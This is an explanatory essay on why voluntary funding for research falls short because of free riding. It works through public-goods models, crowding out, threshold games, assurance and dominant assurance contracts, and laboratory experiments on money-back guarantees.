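# Free riding in research funding, and how assurance contracts try to solve it

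## Why voluntary payments for research fall short

Free riding means not paying for something because one expects to benefit from what others pay for. Research is especially prone to it because the benefits spread widely. A laboratory that publishes a way to detect a disease early helps other laboratories, hospitals and patients, few of whom paid for the work. Governments get around this by taxing people and spending some of the money on science. Charities, crowdfunding sites, groups of libraries and private donors can't tax, so they depend on people choosing to pay. Economists designed assurance contracts for this situation. People pledge money, and the fundraiser collects it only if enough people pledge. A stronger version also pays the pledgers a bonus if the campaign fails. How much either version can help depends on why people hold back.

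### What makes research a public good

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep non-payers from using it. Julian Reiss's *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea of non-rivalry to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and that of excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959. Street lighting has both properties, and rice has neither. Fish in the open sea are hard to fence off, but a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, but everyone inside watches the same film.

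A published finding is a public good. Anyone who reads that a certain compound kills a certain bacterium can use the fact, and using it doesn't wear it out. Reiss distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from any particular steam engine, which is a private one. The inputs to research, such as microscope time, reagents and a researcher's working week, are also private goods that somebody has to buy.

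Not every result is published, though, and a firm can partly exclude others by keeping a result secret. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that using information productively is bound to reveal part of it, and that employees who change firms take knowledge with them. Know-how, the practical skill of getting a technique to work, probably spreads more slowly than a written result, because people mostly learn it from other people.

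Patents reach further into basic research than economists once thought. In an influential 1959 paper on the economics of basic research, Richard Nelson assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature or a description of a natural phenomenon. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, conceded that this was wrong. An American court had decided early in the twentieth century that purified adrenaline counted as man-made because adrenaline never occurs pure in nature, and later patents on isolated genes and proteins follow the same logic. One of Nelson's examples is a patent on an antibody that recognises a marker on the surface of stem cells. The patent also claimed "other antibodies" that recognise the marker, which in effect gave the holder ownership of the marker itself. Nelson still thought it a bad idea to patent such findings, because the holder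 can decide who works on the next step, and some holders have shut out rival researchers.

### Why markets underpay for basic research

Arrow expected a free enterprise economy to spend too little on research, and copying was only one of his reasons. Research is also risky, and nobody can sell proper insurance against a failed project, since a fully insured firm would have much less reason to make the project succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow thought this was an imperfect solution.

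Research results are also hard to charge for. Suppose elaborate tests show that some metal resists high heat. Every later use of the metal for that purpose draws on the finding, and so does the work of another inventor who tests chemically related metals. A patent system that collected payment for all these uses would have to be, in Arrow's phrase, "unimaginably complex and subtle". Selling the information directly is difficult because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

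Both problems get worse the more basic the research is. The results of basic research are useful mainly as inputs to other research, where their value is more conjectural and their link to any eventual product is harder to trace. A firm can profit from them mostly by keeping others from using them, which slows everyone else down. Even a perfect patent would limit the use of an invention. Knowledge costs almost nothing to pass on, and any price above that cost turns away people who could have used it, so inventions are used less when inventors are better at getting paid for them.

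In his 1959 paper, Nelson reached a similar conclusion by considering the benefits of research, which are hard to predict and often large. He also argued that private laboratories do basic research until their own return on the last dollar spent just covers its cost. Other people gain from that dollar too, so its total return is higher than its cost. If universities can do the work as cheaply, the fact that profit-seeking firms do any basic research is therefore evidence that society should buy more of it. Nelson admitted that the argument wasn't airtight, since basic research isn't a uniform commodity with a single price. Applied work has a milder form of the same problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes firms free riding on product and process improvements that other firms discovered.

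Markets still pay for a lot of research. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, puts private spending on research and development at $463 billion a year, against $138 billion from the public sector. Those totals include both product development and basic science, so they don't contradict Arrow, who predicted that markets would underinvest more as research gets more basic. But they are evidence against the view that no research would happen without the state. Nelson came to dislike the market-failure explanation for a related reason: it treats universities as a fix for a failing market, when they have their own history and their own reasons for doing science.

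### How large the shortfall is

Arrow and Nelson wrote mainly about firms. Donors who want the research done for its own sake face a similar problem, and a simple model shows how large it is.

For an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer should keep buying until the last loaf is worth just its price to them. With a public good, everyone benefits from the same unit, so the benefits add up across people. Samuelson's condition for the best amount is that everyone's marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each person) add up to the marginal cost. *Allocation and Distribution* (Bergstrom, 2002) explains that economists find total demand for bread by adding up the quantities people want at each price, but find total demand for a public good by adding up the prices people would pay for each quantity.

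Now take *n* donors. Donor *i* has wealth *w*, gives *g*, and ends up with

*w* − *g* + *b* ln(*G*)

where *G* is the total that all donors give and *b* is a dollar figure for how much the donor cares about the research. The logarithm makes each doubling of the total worth the same amount. With *b* = $10,000, a doubling is worth about $6,900 to each donor, whether it takes the field from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million.

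Giving one more dollar costs a donor $1 and brings them a benefit of *b*/*G*, where *G* is the total raised and *b* measures how much each donor values the research. Donors keep giving while *b*/*G* is above 1 and stop when it reaches 1, at *G* = *b*. This total doesn't depend on the number of donors, so a hundred people who value the research equally raise no more than one of them would alone.

By Samuelson's condition, the best total is reached when everybody's combined benefit from an extra dollar, *nb*/*G*, equals its $1 cost, so *G* = *nb*. With 100 donors and *b* = $10,000, the best total is $1,000,000, but voluntary giving stops at $10,000. At that point, the next dollar would bring its giver $1 of benefit and the whole group $100.

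This leaves everyone worse off. If the hundred each gave $100, they would raise the $10,000. If they each gave $10,000 instead, each would be about $36,000 better off after paying. But the large gifts would not last, because a donor who secretly kept their $10,000 would shrink the total by only one percent, which is worth about $100 to them. Lecture notes from Tel Aviv University attribute the problem to donors sharing the benefit while each alone bears the cost of their own gift. The notes also discuss a subsidy as a remedy. In the model here, it would have to cover 99 cents of every dollar given, and taxes would have to pay for it.

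The model assumes, for simplicity, that research is worth the same to a donor however rich they are. Economists call such preferences quasilinear, and they allow the model to have a single best total. Bergstrom shows that in general the best total depends on how wealth is divided. He also thinks the assumption is unrealistic, since it implies that rich and poor communities would choose the same public goods, which they don't. The exact hundredfold gap therefore depends on the model's assumptions, but a gap of some size remains under much more general ones.

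### Crowding out

The same model predicts that government funding can fail to increase total spending on research. Suppose the hundred donors are giving $100 each, and the government taxes each of them $50 and spends the $5,000 on the same research. Donors still want to stop when the total reaches $10,000, so together they cut their gifts by $5,000, and total funding stays the same. This is called crowding out, where one donor gives less because another gives more. Government funding raises the total only once it exceeds $10,000, because by then donors have no gifts left to cut.

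Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in 1986 that the result doesn't depend on the logarithm or on quasilinear preferences. Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2019) review the proof in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. A donor who takes everyone else's gifts as given is in effect choosing the total, out of their own wealth plus whatever others put in. Suppose each of 100 donors pays a $50 tax that goes to research. If the other 99 each cut their gift by $50, research loses $4,950 in gifts and gains $5,000 in tax money, so the amount coming from elsewhere rises by $50, while the donor's own wealth falls by $50. The donor has the same options as before, so they choose the same total and cut their own gift by $50 too. For the same reason, moving money from one giver to another doesn't change the total. The argument holds only if everyone taxed already gives, and the tax takes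 less from each than they were giving. A tax on people who give nothing does raise the total. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, recall that economists found these results startling when they appeared.

Actual donors react far less. According to Reiss, most studies find little or no crowding out, and the best-known estimates, for American public radio, are that a dollar of government money reduces private gifts by 12 to 19 cents. For research, *Five Free-Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from the think tank ITIF, argues the opposite, that federal grants attract industry money because firms can build on what public research discovers. ITIF was arguing for a bigger federal budget, but the mechanism is believable. Nelson made a similar point against Terence Kealey, a critic of public science funding, in *A Science Funding Contrarian*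 in Issues in Science and Technology, writing that private companies develop nearly all modern drugs but rely heavily on publicly funded knowledge. However, a firm developing its own product isn't giving to a common pot, so this evidence doesn't show how a charity's donors would respond to a government grant.

### Why people give more than this

The model predicts full crowding out, but observed crowding out is 12 to 19 cents on the dollar, so something in the model is wrong. It also gives implausible results when donors differ. If 99 of them have a *b* of $10,000 and one has a *b* of $12,000, the total settles at $12,000 and that one person pays all of it. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved more generally that the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and judged that a model like this had little predictive power. Bernheim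 (1986) had already found that untenable conclusions follow if people care about their own gift only for what it adds to the total.

Economists usually fix the model by assuming that people also enjoy giving for its own sake, an effect called warm glow. This adds a term, *a* ln(*g*), so that donors value their own gifts regardless of the effect on the total. If *a* is $500, a figure chosen only for illustration, each of the hundred donors gives $600 instead of $100, and research gets $60,000. The $50 tax now reduces each donor's gift by about $8, or 16 cents per dollar of tax, which is close to the public radio estimates. Warm glow on this scale removes most of the crowding out, but research still gets only about 6 percent of the best total, which is a little over $1 million.

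Private benefits also encourage people to contribute. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups often pay for a public good by offering members a private benefit, such as a union's cheaper insurance. A donor to research might get a named laboratory or an early look at the results. Arrow thought non-financial motives among researchers and their patrons partly explained the basic research that universities and private individuals were already doing. Some people also give more when they see others giving, which experimenters call conditional cooperation.

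Laboratory games give a rough idea of how much these motives lead people to contribute. In a game designed by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, as described in Harvard lecture notes, five people each get ten tokens. Each token pays $1 to a player who keeps it, or 50 cents to each of the five if it goes into the common pot. If everyone keeps all their tokens, each player ends up with $10, and if everyone contributes them all, each ends up with $25. A purely self-interested player would still keep every token. According to Reiss, contributions in games of this kind are typically between 40 and 60 percent of the best total, and they fall with repetition but never to zero. The groups are small, usually made up of students, and play for small sums, so there's no particular reason to expect the same percentage from strangers asked to fund a laboratory.

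Garrett Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, describes an aversion to being a "sucker", the person whose contributions others live off. This aversion can stop someone from paying even when paying would leave them better off.

### Ten donors and one study

The log model suits funding that can be any amount, but many research projects have a fixed price, and a simpler example works better for those. Ten donors each value a study at $100, for a total of $1,000, and the study costs $800. If each pays an equal share of $80, each comes out $20 ahead. The economist Alexander Tabarrok used these numbers in 2017 in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better*.

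Suppose the fundraiser keeps all donations, even if they fall short and the study never starts. Each donor's best choice then depends on what the other nine do.

| The other nine give, in total | This donor gives $80 | This donor gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $720 | Loses $80 | $0 |
| From $720 to just under $800 | Gains $20 | $0 |
| $800 or more | Gains $20 | Gains $100 |

Giving is the better choice only in the middle row, where the donor is pivotal: their own $80 decides whether the study happens.

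A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. This example has several. One is that nobody gives, because a lone donor who paid $80 would lose it without funding the study. Another is that all ten give $80, because anyone who stopped would leave the study unfunded and lose a $20 gain. A third is that nine donors pay about $88.89 each and the tenth pays nothing. Each of the nine is still about $11 ahead, but the tenth is $100 ahead, so everyone would rather be the tenth.

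A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a person whatever everyone else does. Keeping the token is dominant in the token game, because a kept token returns $1 and a contributed token returns its owner 50 cents no matter what the other four players do. The ten donors have no dominant strategy, since their better choice changes from row to row of the table. Hampton, in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, objected to the habit of treating every free-rider problem as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which not cooperating is dominant. Which kind of case it is depends a lot on group size. David Hume wrote in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each can see that the project collapses if they drop out, but that a thousand people can't. Two neighbours are always in the middle row of the table. With a thousand donors, hardly anyone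 expects to be in that row, and without it giving nothing is dominant.

In both the top and bottom rows, the donor does better to keep the money. In the bottom row the study goes ahead anyway, so a donor who keeps the money is free riding. In the top row the donor would pay $80 for a study worth $100, but holds back because too few others seem likely to pay and the money would be wasted. This is the assurance problem. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, credits the distinction between this and free riding to Amartya Sen in 1967 and David Schmidtz in 1991, and illustrates it with a town that must build a six-foot dike before a river floods. Everyone in the town refuses on principle to free ride, but nobody knows this about the others. Anyone who expects the rest to stay at home will stay at home too, since work on a three-foot dike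 would be wasted. If they all expect this, the town floods even though nobody in it is a free rider.

Learning that the others are certain to pay would make a donor with the assurance problem more willing to pay and a free rider less willing, which is one way to tell the two problems apart. In practice a fundraiser sees only that the money hasn't arrived, and can't easily tell which kind of donor stayed away. An assurance contract returns the money when a campaign falls short, which removes the $80 loss in the top row but doesn't change the bottom row.

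### Research that comes in lumps

The assurance problem arises only when funding below some threshold is wasted, which is true of only some research. A half-built telescope is useless. A clinical trial that needs 400 patients to detect an effect and runs out of money at 150 will probably not settle the question, and the patients will have gone through it for little. Economists call such goods lumpy. Tabarrok limits his analysis to goods that come in natural lumps or whose right size somebody can work out in advance, such as a lighthouse that has to be visible from a known set of rocks.

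Other research can grow or shrink with its funding. A fund for doctoral students can support three of them or thirty, and a laboratory can run more experiments or fewer. The log model describes this kind of research. It has no assurance problem, because every dollar buys something whatever other people do, so the whole gap between $10,000 and $1,000,000 in that model is due to free riding. A threshold, the sum at which a project goes ahead, would be artificial here and possibly harmful. If a campaign set a threshold of $1,000,000, collected pledges for $600,000 and then returned them all, $600,000 of useful research would not get done.

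A fundraiser can often cut divisible research into lumps by asking for money for one named experiment with its own budget instead of for a laboratory in general. The budget has to be about right, and estimating it is harder for research than for a lighthouse. The budget also pays only for the work and doesn't guarantee a useful result. A dike built to six feet holds back the river, but a trial that enrols all 400 patients may still find that the drug does nothing. The $100 value that each donor in the example places on the study therefore has to be what running it is worth to them before anyone knows the result.

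## The assurance contract: pay only if enough others pay

A fundraiser can set the threshold, or provision point, of an assurance contract at the project's budget. If pledges fall short of it, the fundraiser returns the money or never charges anyone.

### From subscription lists to research contracts

Publishers used a similar arrangement long before economists wrote about assurance contracts. In eighteenth-century Britain, people who wanted to print an expensive book often sold it by subscription, collecting names, and usually part of the price, before they paid for the printing. From the list of names, they could judge whether the book was likely to cover its costs. But a book is a private good, and people who didn't subscribe didn't get a copy unless they bought one later, so free riding was hardly an issue.

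Schneider and Pommerehne (1981), in *Free Riding and Collective Action*, studied free riding through a book offer. A woman posing as a publisher's representative offered economics students in Zurich advance copies of their professor's textbook, which most of them wanted for their final exams. In one round, every student would get a copy, however little they had offered, if students at three universities together offered 4,200 Swiss francs. If the total fell short, no one would get a copy. In the next round, the students heard that a foundation would cover any shortfall, so they no longer had to worry that others would offer too little, and only the temptation to free ride remained. On average, students offered clearly more than zero in both rounds, but less than the book was worth to them.

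The economist Earl Brubaker had suggested why people might behave like this. In *Free Ride, Free Revelation, or Golden Rule?* (1975), he complained that economists had fully worked out only the arguments that make free riding look important. Someone who wants a public good may fear that others won't commit enough money, and still be willing to commit money if the others do too. Tabarrok names Brubaker as an early supporter of using assurance contracts to pay for public goods.

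The philosopher David Schmidtz developed the idea into an argument about the state. His doctoral dissertation, *Public goods and the justification of political authority* (1988), argued that people might contribute much more under such contracts than conventional theory predicts, but left open whether it would be worth switching from taxes. The book that followed in 1991, *The Limits of Government*, used medical research as its example. Dan Garrett's review of the book, *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, quotes the contract Schmidtz proposed for an AIDS research project. It binds a signer only if the rest of the group commits enough for the project to return more to that signer than the signer pays.

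Schmidtz saw that this clause addresses the assurance problem but not free riding, and gave some reasons why projects might succeed anyway. People may enjoy taking part. The project may be able to reserve some of the benefit, such as access to a vaccine, for contributors. Or the contract can require everyone to sign, so that nobody can free ride.

### The dike with and without a contract

Tabarrok illustrates the effect of each kind of contract with a story about a town that needs a six-foot dike. Each townsperson's payoff depends on whether they help and whether the others do.

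| | Others stay home, this person helps | Others stay home, this person stays home | Others help, this person helps | Others help, this person stays home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Without a contract, staying home is better whatever the others do. It avoids 100 of wasted labour if the others stay home too, and is worth 50 more than helping if they build the dike.

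Suppose the mayor asks volunteers to meet at the town hall and promises that work will start only if enough come to reach six feet in time. Nobody can waste their effort any more, so the payoff of −100 becomes 0. Someone who expects the others to come still does better by staying in bed, with a payoff of 950 instead of 900. Tabarrok concluded that self-interested people would all stay home and the town would flood, although altruism or fear of the neighbours' disapproval might save it.

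If the mayor instead requires everyone in town to come, the 950 disappears as well, because anyone who stays home now guarantees a flood. Helping is never worse than staying home, and it is better by 900 if everybody else helps.

Tabarrok's conclusion about the middle row is too pessimistic, because the table treats "the others" as a single group that either turns up in sufficient numbers or doesn't. Suppose the dike needs 80 people out of 100, and 79 have arrived. The next person's help decides whether the dike holds, and that person would rather help than be flooded. Exactly 80 people helping is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since none of the 80 wants to leave and none of the other 20 wants to join, although the contract doesn't settle who the 20 are.

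### Choosing the threshold

The ten donors who each value an $800 study at $100 face the same choice. An organiser who asks everyone for the same amount can require ten, nine or eight of them to pay. With nine, an exact share would be $88.89, which the table rounds up to $90.

| Payers required | Each pledges | A payer gains | A non-payer gains if the study goes ahead | Refusals the study can survive |
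|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $80 | $20 | No such person | None |
| 9 | $90 | $10 | $100 | 1 |
| 8 | $100 | $0 | $100 | 2 |

If all ten donors must pay, nobody can free ride, because anyone who refuses also cancels the study for themselves. But a single missing donor ends the project, even if that person only forgot the deadline. If each donor had an independent 95 percent chance of signing, all ten would sign about 60 percent of the time. With a hundred donors, the chance that all would sign is less than 1 percent.

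If the contract required only nine of the ten donors to sign, and each still had a 95 percent chance of signing, it would succeed about 91 percent of the time. But each donor's chance of signing would probably fall, because everyone would rather be the one who doesn't pay while the other nine do.

How far it might fall depends on what donors expect of each other. If all nine others pledge, a donor who also pledges ends up with $10 instead of $100. If exactly eight others pledge, a donor who also pledges ends up with $10 instead of $0. In every other case, pledging makes no difference. Since a donor who pledges either loses $90 or gains $10, pledging is worthwhile only if exactly eight of the others are at least nine times as likely to pledge as all nine. If each of the others pledges independently with probability *p*, the ratio of the two chances is 9(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is at least nine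 only when *p* is one half or less.

Ten donors who each decide by tossing a coin are therefore in equilibrium. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, meaning that people choose at random with fixed probabilities. At least nine of the ten pledge only about 1 percent of the time. Real donors can talk to each other, and an organiser can approach them one by one, so they should do better. But a threshold below full participation works well only if something other than the contract decides who doesn't have to pledge.

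### What economists proved about refunds

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games of this kind, in which each person pays either a fixed amount or nothing, and the good is provided if enough people pay. They compared a rule under which contributors lose their money if too few people pay with one that refunds it. Under both rules, it is an equilibrium for exactly the efficient number of people to contribute. The refund keeps all the equilibria in which nobody chooses at random, and adds more.

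With ten donors and a threshold of nine, there are 11 equilibria without a refund. In one, nobody pays, and in the other ten, nine people pay and a different donor is left out each time. With a refund, any pattern with seven or fewer pledges is also an equilibrium, because the people who pledged lose nothing and no single newcomer could bring the total to nine. That makes 978 equilibria, and the threshold isn't met in any of the 967 new ones.

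Nothing in the theory makes all equilibria equally probable, so a large number of failing ones doesn't make failure likely. Palfrey and Rosenthal also found that for every equilibrium without a refund in which people randomise whether to contribute, there is a corresponding one with a refund in which more people contribute on average. These randomised equilibria disappear as the group gets large.

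Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people give any amount they liked. In their main example, neighbours contribute towards a streetlight. A collector buys it if the gifts cover the cost and refunds everything otherwise. There are again many Nash equilibria. A set of gifts is an equilibrium if it adds up exactly to the cost and nobody gives more than the light is worth to them, or if it falls so far short that no neighbour would find it worthwhile to fill the gap alone.

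Suppose a light costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbours (Bagnoli and Lipman's example, with the numbers scaled up). If neither contributes, neither can do better by buying the light alone, because that would mean paying $100 for something worth $60 to the buyer. Together, though, they could pay $100 for a light worth $120 to the two of them.

Bagnoli and Lipman ruled out such outcomes with a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. It has two parts:

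- **No dominated choices.** People never make a gift if some other gift would always serve them at least as well and sometimes better. Giving $60 or more for the light fails this test, because a slightly smaller gift does no worse and sometimes leaves the giver better off.
- **Robustness to mistakes.** Each person's choice must still be best when there is a tiny chance that the others will slip and give some other amount, so long as the slips aren't dominated choices either.

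The equilibria that pass are called undominated perfect equilibria. The first part of the test matters most for the two neighbours. Each knows that the other will give less than $60, so a gift of $40 or less can never pay for the light. A larger gift sometimes can, and the collector returns it if the total falls short, so both give more than $40. Suppose they give $45 each. Either could then raise their gift to $55, get the light and come out $5 ahead, so falling short is no longer an equilibrium.

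Ruling out failure in larger groups requires the second part. Suppose the gifts fall short, and one donor has the most room to give more before reaching what the light is worth to them. If this donor's gift stays the same, the light goes up only if somebody else accidentally gives too much. If the donor raises their gift enough to replace any one of those accidents, the light can go up with one fewer accident. When accidents are very rare, needing one fewer makes success far more likely, so the donor would rather give more.

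Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the outcomes that survive are exactly those in the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by leaving and using only its own money. For the ten donors, this means that the study gets exactly $800 and nobody pays more than $100. Ten payments of $80 qualify, but so do nine of about $88.89 with nothing from the tenth. The theorem therefore guarantees an efficient outcome, in which the study happens, but not a fair split of the cost.

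The proof also assumes complete information, meaning that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else and knows that the others know it. Bagnoli and Lipman called this "a very strong assumption". Someone who has to guess at the others' values may give a little less and accept a somewhat higher risk of failure, and if many people do so, the project falls through. Bagnoli and Lipman pointed out that the good equilibria survive a small amount of uncertainty, but this doesn't rule out bad equilibria coming back.

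### Projects that come in several sizes

A street may need more than one light, and many research programmes can also be larger or smaller. Extending the contract by collecting money once and buying as many lights as the money will buy can fail badly. Suppose two neighbours each value a first light at $100 and a second at $70. The first costs $100 and the second $130. Both are worth buying, since the first is worth $200 to the pair and the second $140. But if the gifts add up to $230, at least one neighbour is giving $115 or more. That neighbour can give $100 less, lose only the second light, and be $30 better off, so no equilibrium of this game pays for both lights.

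Bagnoli and Lipman proposed collecting for one light at a time and stopping permanently when a round falls short. A donor who cuts a gift then loses the group a whole light, as in the simple game. Even so, they needed a still stricter notion of equilibrium to guarantee the efficient number of lights. The steps also have to be large compared with the smallest change anyone can make to a gift. If they shrink to nothing, the group ends up with only as much as the member who wants it most would have bought alone, as happened with the hundred donors in the logarithmic model. A laboratory that raises money for a pilot study and then separately for the full trial is using large steps, unlike a general research fund that accepts any sum.

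### Why failure is still an equilibrium

Tabarrok took the failing equilibria more seriously than Bagnoli and Lipman did. When everyone must pledge, *N* people can pledge or abstain in 2^*N* possible patterns, and Tabarrok counts all of them as equilibria in a footnote. The correct number is 2^*N* − *N*, because in the *N* patterns with exactly one abstainer, that person would gain by joining. If two or more people abstain, none of them can get the project funded by joining alone and the pledgers lose nothing, so nobody has a reason to change.

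With ten donors there are 1,014 pure-strategy equilibria, and with the 25 people in Tabarrok's footnote there are 33,554,407. In each case, the project goes ahead in only one equilibrium.

Tabarrok thought this one good equilibrium was fragile, because a single person who picks the wrong option by mistake floods the town. Bagnoli and Lipman used the possibility of mistakes to argue the opposite. When pledging is free, their argument is better. A donor who worries that somebody else will forget to sign has no reason to hold back, since they get their money back if that happens. There is also some chance that everybody else will sign, in which case pledging gains the donor $20.

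This stops being true once pledging takes some effort, even a walk to the town hall. Suppose filling in the form is $1 worth of trouble for each of the ten donors. Anyone who pledges to a project that fails is then $1 worse off than if they hadn't pledged. Tabarrok noted that this leaves only two equilibria, one where everyone pledges and one where nobody does. Bagnoli and Lipman's refinement no longer removes the second, because a donor who is nearly certain that the others won't pledge strictly prefers not to pledge either, even with a tiny chance of mistakes.

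Which of the two happens depends on what people believe. Signing costs a donor $1 and gains them $20 if everyone else signs, so it's worthwhile only if they see at least a 5 percent chance that all nine others will sign. If donors decide independently, each of the others has to seem about 72 percent likely to sign. With a hundred donors and the same payoffs, each has to seem about 97 percent likely. Pessimism is also self-fulfilling, as it was for the townspeople who expected their neighbours to stay at home. Tabarrok's solution was to pay people a bonus for pledging to a campaign that fails.

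### What the organiser has to know

This assumes the organiser has asked for the right amount from each donor. Suppose nine donors value the study at $100 and the tenth at only $70. Together they value it at $970, more than its $800 cost, but a contract that requires $80 from everyone will fail because the tenth donor would lose $10 by signing. An organiser who knew these values could ask the tenth for $70 and the others for about $81 each.

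Asking people what the study is worth to them won't reliably produce those numbers. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes Samuelson's warning that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Tabarrok's 1998 paper distinguishes getting people to reveal what a good is worth to them from getting them to contribute, and mostly deals with the second problem. If people choose their own amounts, as in Bagnoli and Lipman's work, the organiser doesn't need to know what the study is worth to each donor, but the donors need to know this about one another.

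Schmidtz called people who don't want a project at the asking price "honest holdouts", and a contract that needs everyone's signature gives other people a reason to imitate them. Klosko (1992), reviewing Schmidtz's book, observed that one person who refuses to sign gains enormous leverage over the rest. Garrett showed how this could work if the organiser can try again. Suppose nine donors sign for $80 each, but the contract fails because a tenth refuses. The organiser assumes the tenth is an honest holdout and offers the nine a new contract at $90 each. The tenth donor would have gained $20 by signing the first contract, but gains $100 if the second succeeds. The tenth donor therefore gains more on average by refusing if the second contract has more than a one in five chance of success.

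The organiser can remove the temptation by committing in advance to a single attempt, but must then abandon a good project if the holdout was honest. Garrett thought delay and social pressure might also be enough to persuade a pretender to contribute. Klosko doubted that any of this would work in a large society, where nobody would know whether a particular person had contributed. That seems a bigger problem for labour on a dike than for money, which an organiser can count.

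It is also hard to find enough of the right people. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that contracts with a bonus usually can't raise large sums because it's hard to identify many people who all value a project above some minimum. A plain assurance contract that asks everyone for an equal pledge has the same weakness. For a study of a rare disease, the organiser may have a list of affected families and know roughly what each can afford. But the people who would benefit from a better method of purifying proteins are scattered across thousands of laboratories, and many don't yet know they will need it.

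The organiser also has to know what the project will cost. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found that when people must contribute before the cost is known, there is often no Nash equilibrium that provides enough, so no refinement can pick out a good one. For some patterns of uncertainty this happens no matter how small the uncertainty is, and with enough uncertainty it always happens. An $800 threshold for the ten donors' study works as the theory describes only if the study costs $800, and laboratories often don't know what an experiment costs until they have done it.

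## Does a money-back promise raise more? Laboratory groups and a Florida university

How much a refund increases donations depends on whether people hold back mainly because they fear their money will be wasted or because they hope others will pay. Researchers have tried to measure the effect in laboratory games, where they can set exactly what the public good is worth to each player, and in a real appeal for donations to a university.

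### Fear and greed in groups of seven

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested the two motives separately in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*. Ledyard (1994) describes the set-up in *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research*. Each player in a group of seven had $5 and decided, once, whether to contribute all of it or none. If enough players contributed (three in some groups, five in others), everyone received $10, so contributors ended up with $10 and the others with $15. If too few contributed, the contributors lost their money.

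Other groups played with one rule changed. Under a money-back guarantee, contributors got their $5 back if the group missed the threshold, as in an assurance contract. Under a "fair share" rule, the experimenters made non-contributors pay too if the group reached the threshold, so everyone ended up with $10. The table shows a player's final earnings, first for contributing and then for keeping the $5.

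| What the other six do | No guarantee | Money-back guarantee | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few contribute, even with this player's $5 | $0 or $5 | $5 or $5 | $0 or $5 |
| They are exactly one contributor short | $10 or $5 | $10 or $5 | $10 or $5 |
| Enough contribute without this player | $10 or $15 | $10 or $15 | $10 or $10 |

The guarantee removes the fear of losing $5, and the fair-share rule removes the chance to gain $5 at the others' expense. The fair-share rule had a much larger effect on how many people contributed.

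| Rule | Three contributors needed | Five contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 51% | 64% |
| Money-back guarantee | 61% | 65% |
| Fair share | 86% | 93% |

Dawes and colleagues found no significant difference between the guarantee and the ordinary game, so the ten-point gap in the first column may be due to chance. The fair-share rule did significantly better than the ordinary game.

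The stakes can't explain this, because the loss a player might fear and the gain a player might be greedy for were both $5. The odds can't explain it either. Suppose five contributors are needed and each of the other six players has a 64 percent chance of contributing, the rate in the ordinary game. About 37 percent of the time, too few of the others contribute for one more player to help, and about 30 percent of the time, enough contribute without that player. A player who guessed these odds correctly had slightly more reason for fear than for greed, yet removing the fear raised the contribution rate by one percentage point and removing the greed raised it by 29.

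Dawes and colleagues thought that a guarantee undermines itself. A player who learns that contributing is safe expects the others to contribute, and so does better by keeping the $5 and ending up with $15. Under the fair-share rule, a player who expects the group to succeed gains nothing by holding out. The players' predictions about each other gave this explanation some support, but Dawes and colleagues concluded that other motives were also needed to explain the results.

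A difference of a few percentage points in how often individuals contribute can matter a lot or hardly at all to whether a group succeeds. If seven people decide independently and five must contribute, the group succeeds about 51 percent of the time at a 64 percent contribution rate, about 53 percent of the time at 65 percent, and almost always at 93 percent. The fair-share rule, however, is closer to a tax than to a pledge. A professional association could use it by adding a levy to its members' dues, but a charity writing to strangers can't bill the ones who didn't answer.

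### What happens when groups play again and again

These players decided only once. The guarantee looks much more useful in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999), where Canadian students played the same game for 14 or 25 rounds. Each of the ten players in a group had ten tokens per round, and in most of the 45 sessions they could contribute as many as they liked. If the group reached a threshold of 25, 50 or 75 tokens, every player received a reward. If it fell short, players got their contributions back in some sessions and lost them in others.

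The difference is clearest in the sessions with low rewards. In all of those below, each player would have come out only 2.5 tokens ahead if the group had shared the cost equally.

| Threshold | Guarantee | Average total, rounds 1–5 | Average total, rounds 21–25 | Times reached in 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 39.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50 | No | 15.8 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 50 | Yes | 45.5 | 49.2 | 7 |
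| 75 | No | 35.6 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 75 | Yes | 67.1 | 73.8 | 2 |
| 75 | Yes | 67.1 | 65.9 | 3 |

Contributions fell to almost nothing without a money-back guarantee but stayed near the threshold throughout the session with one, though the group often just missed it. One of the groups with a 75-token threshold averaged 73.8 tokens over its last five rounds, yet over the whole session it reached the threshold no more often than the group whose contributions had fallen to almost nothing.

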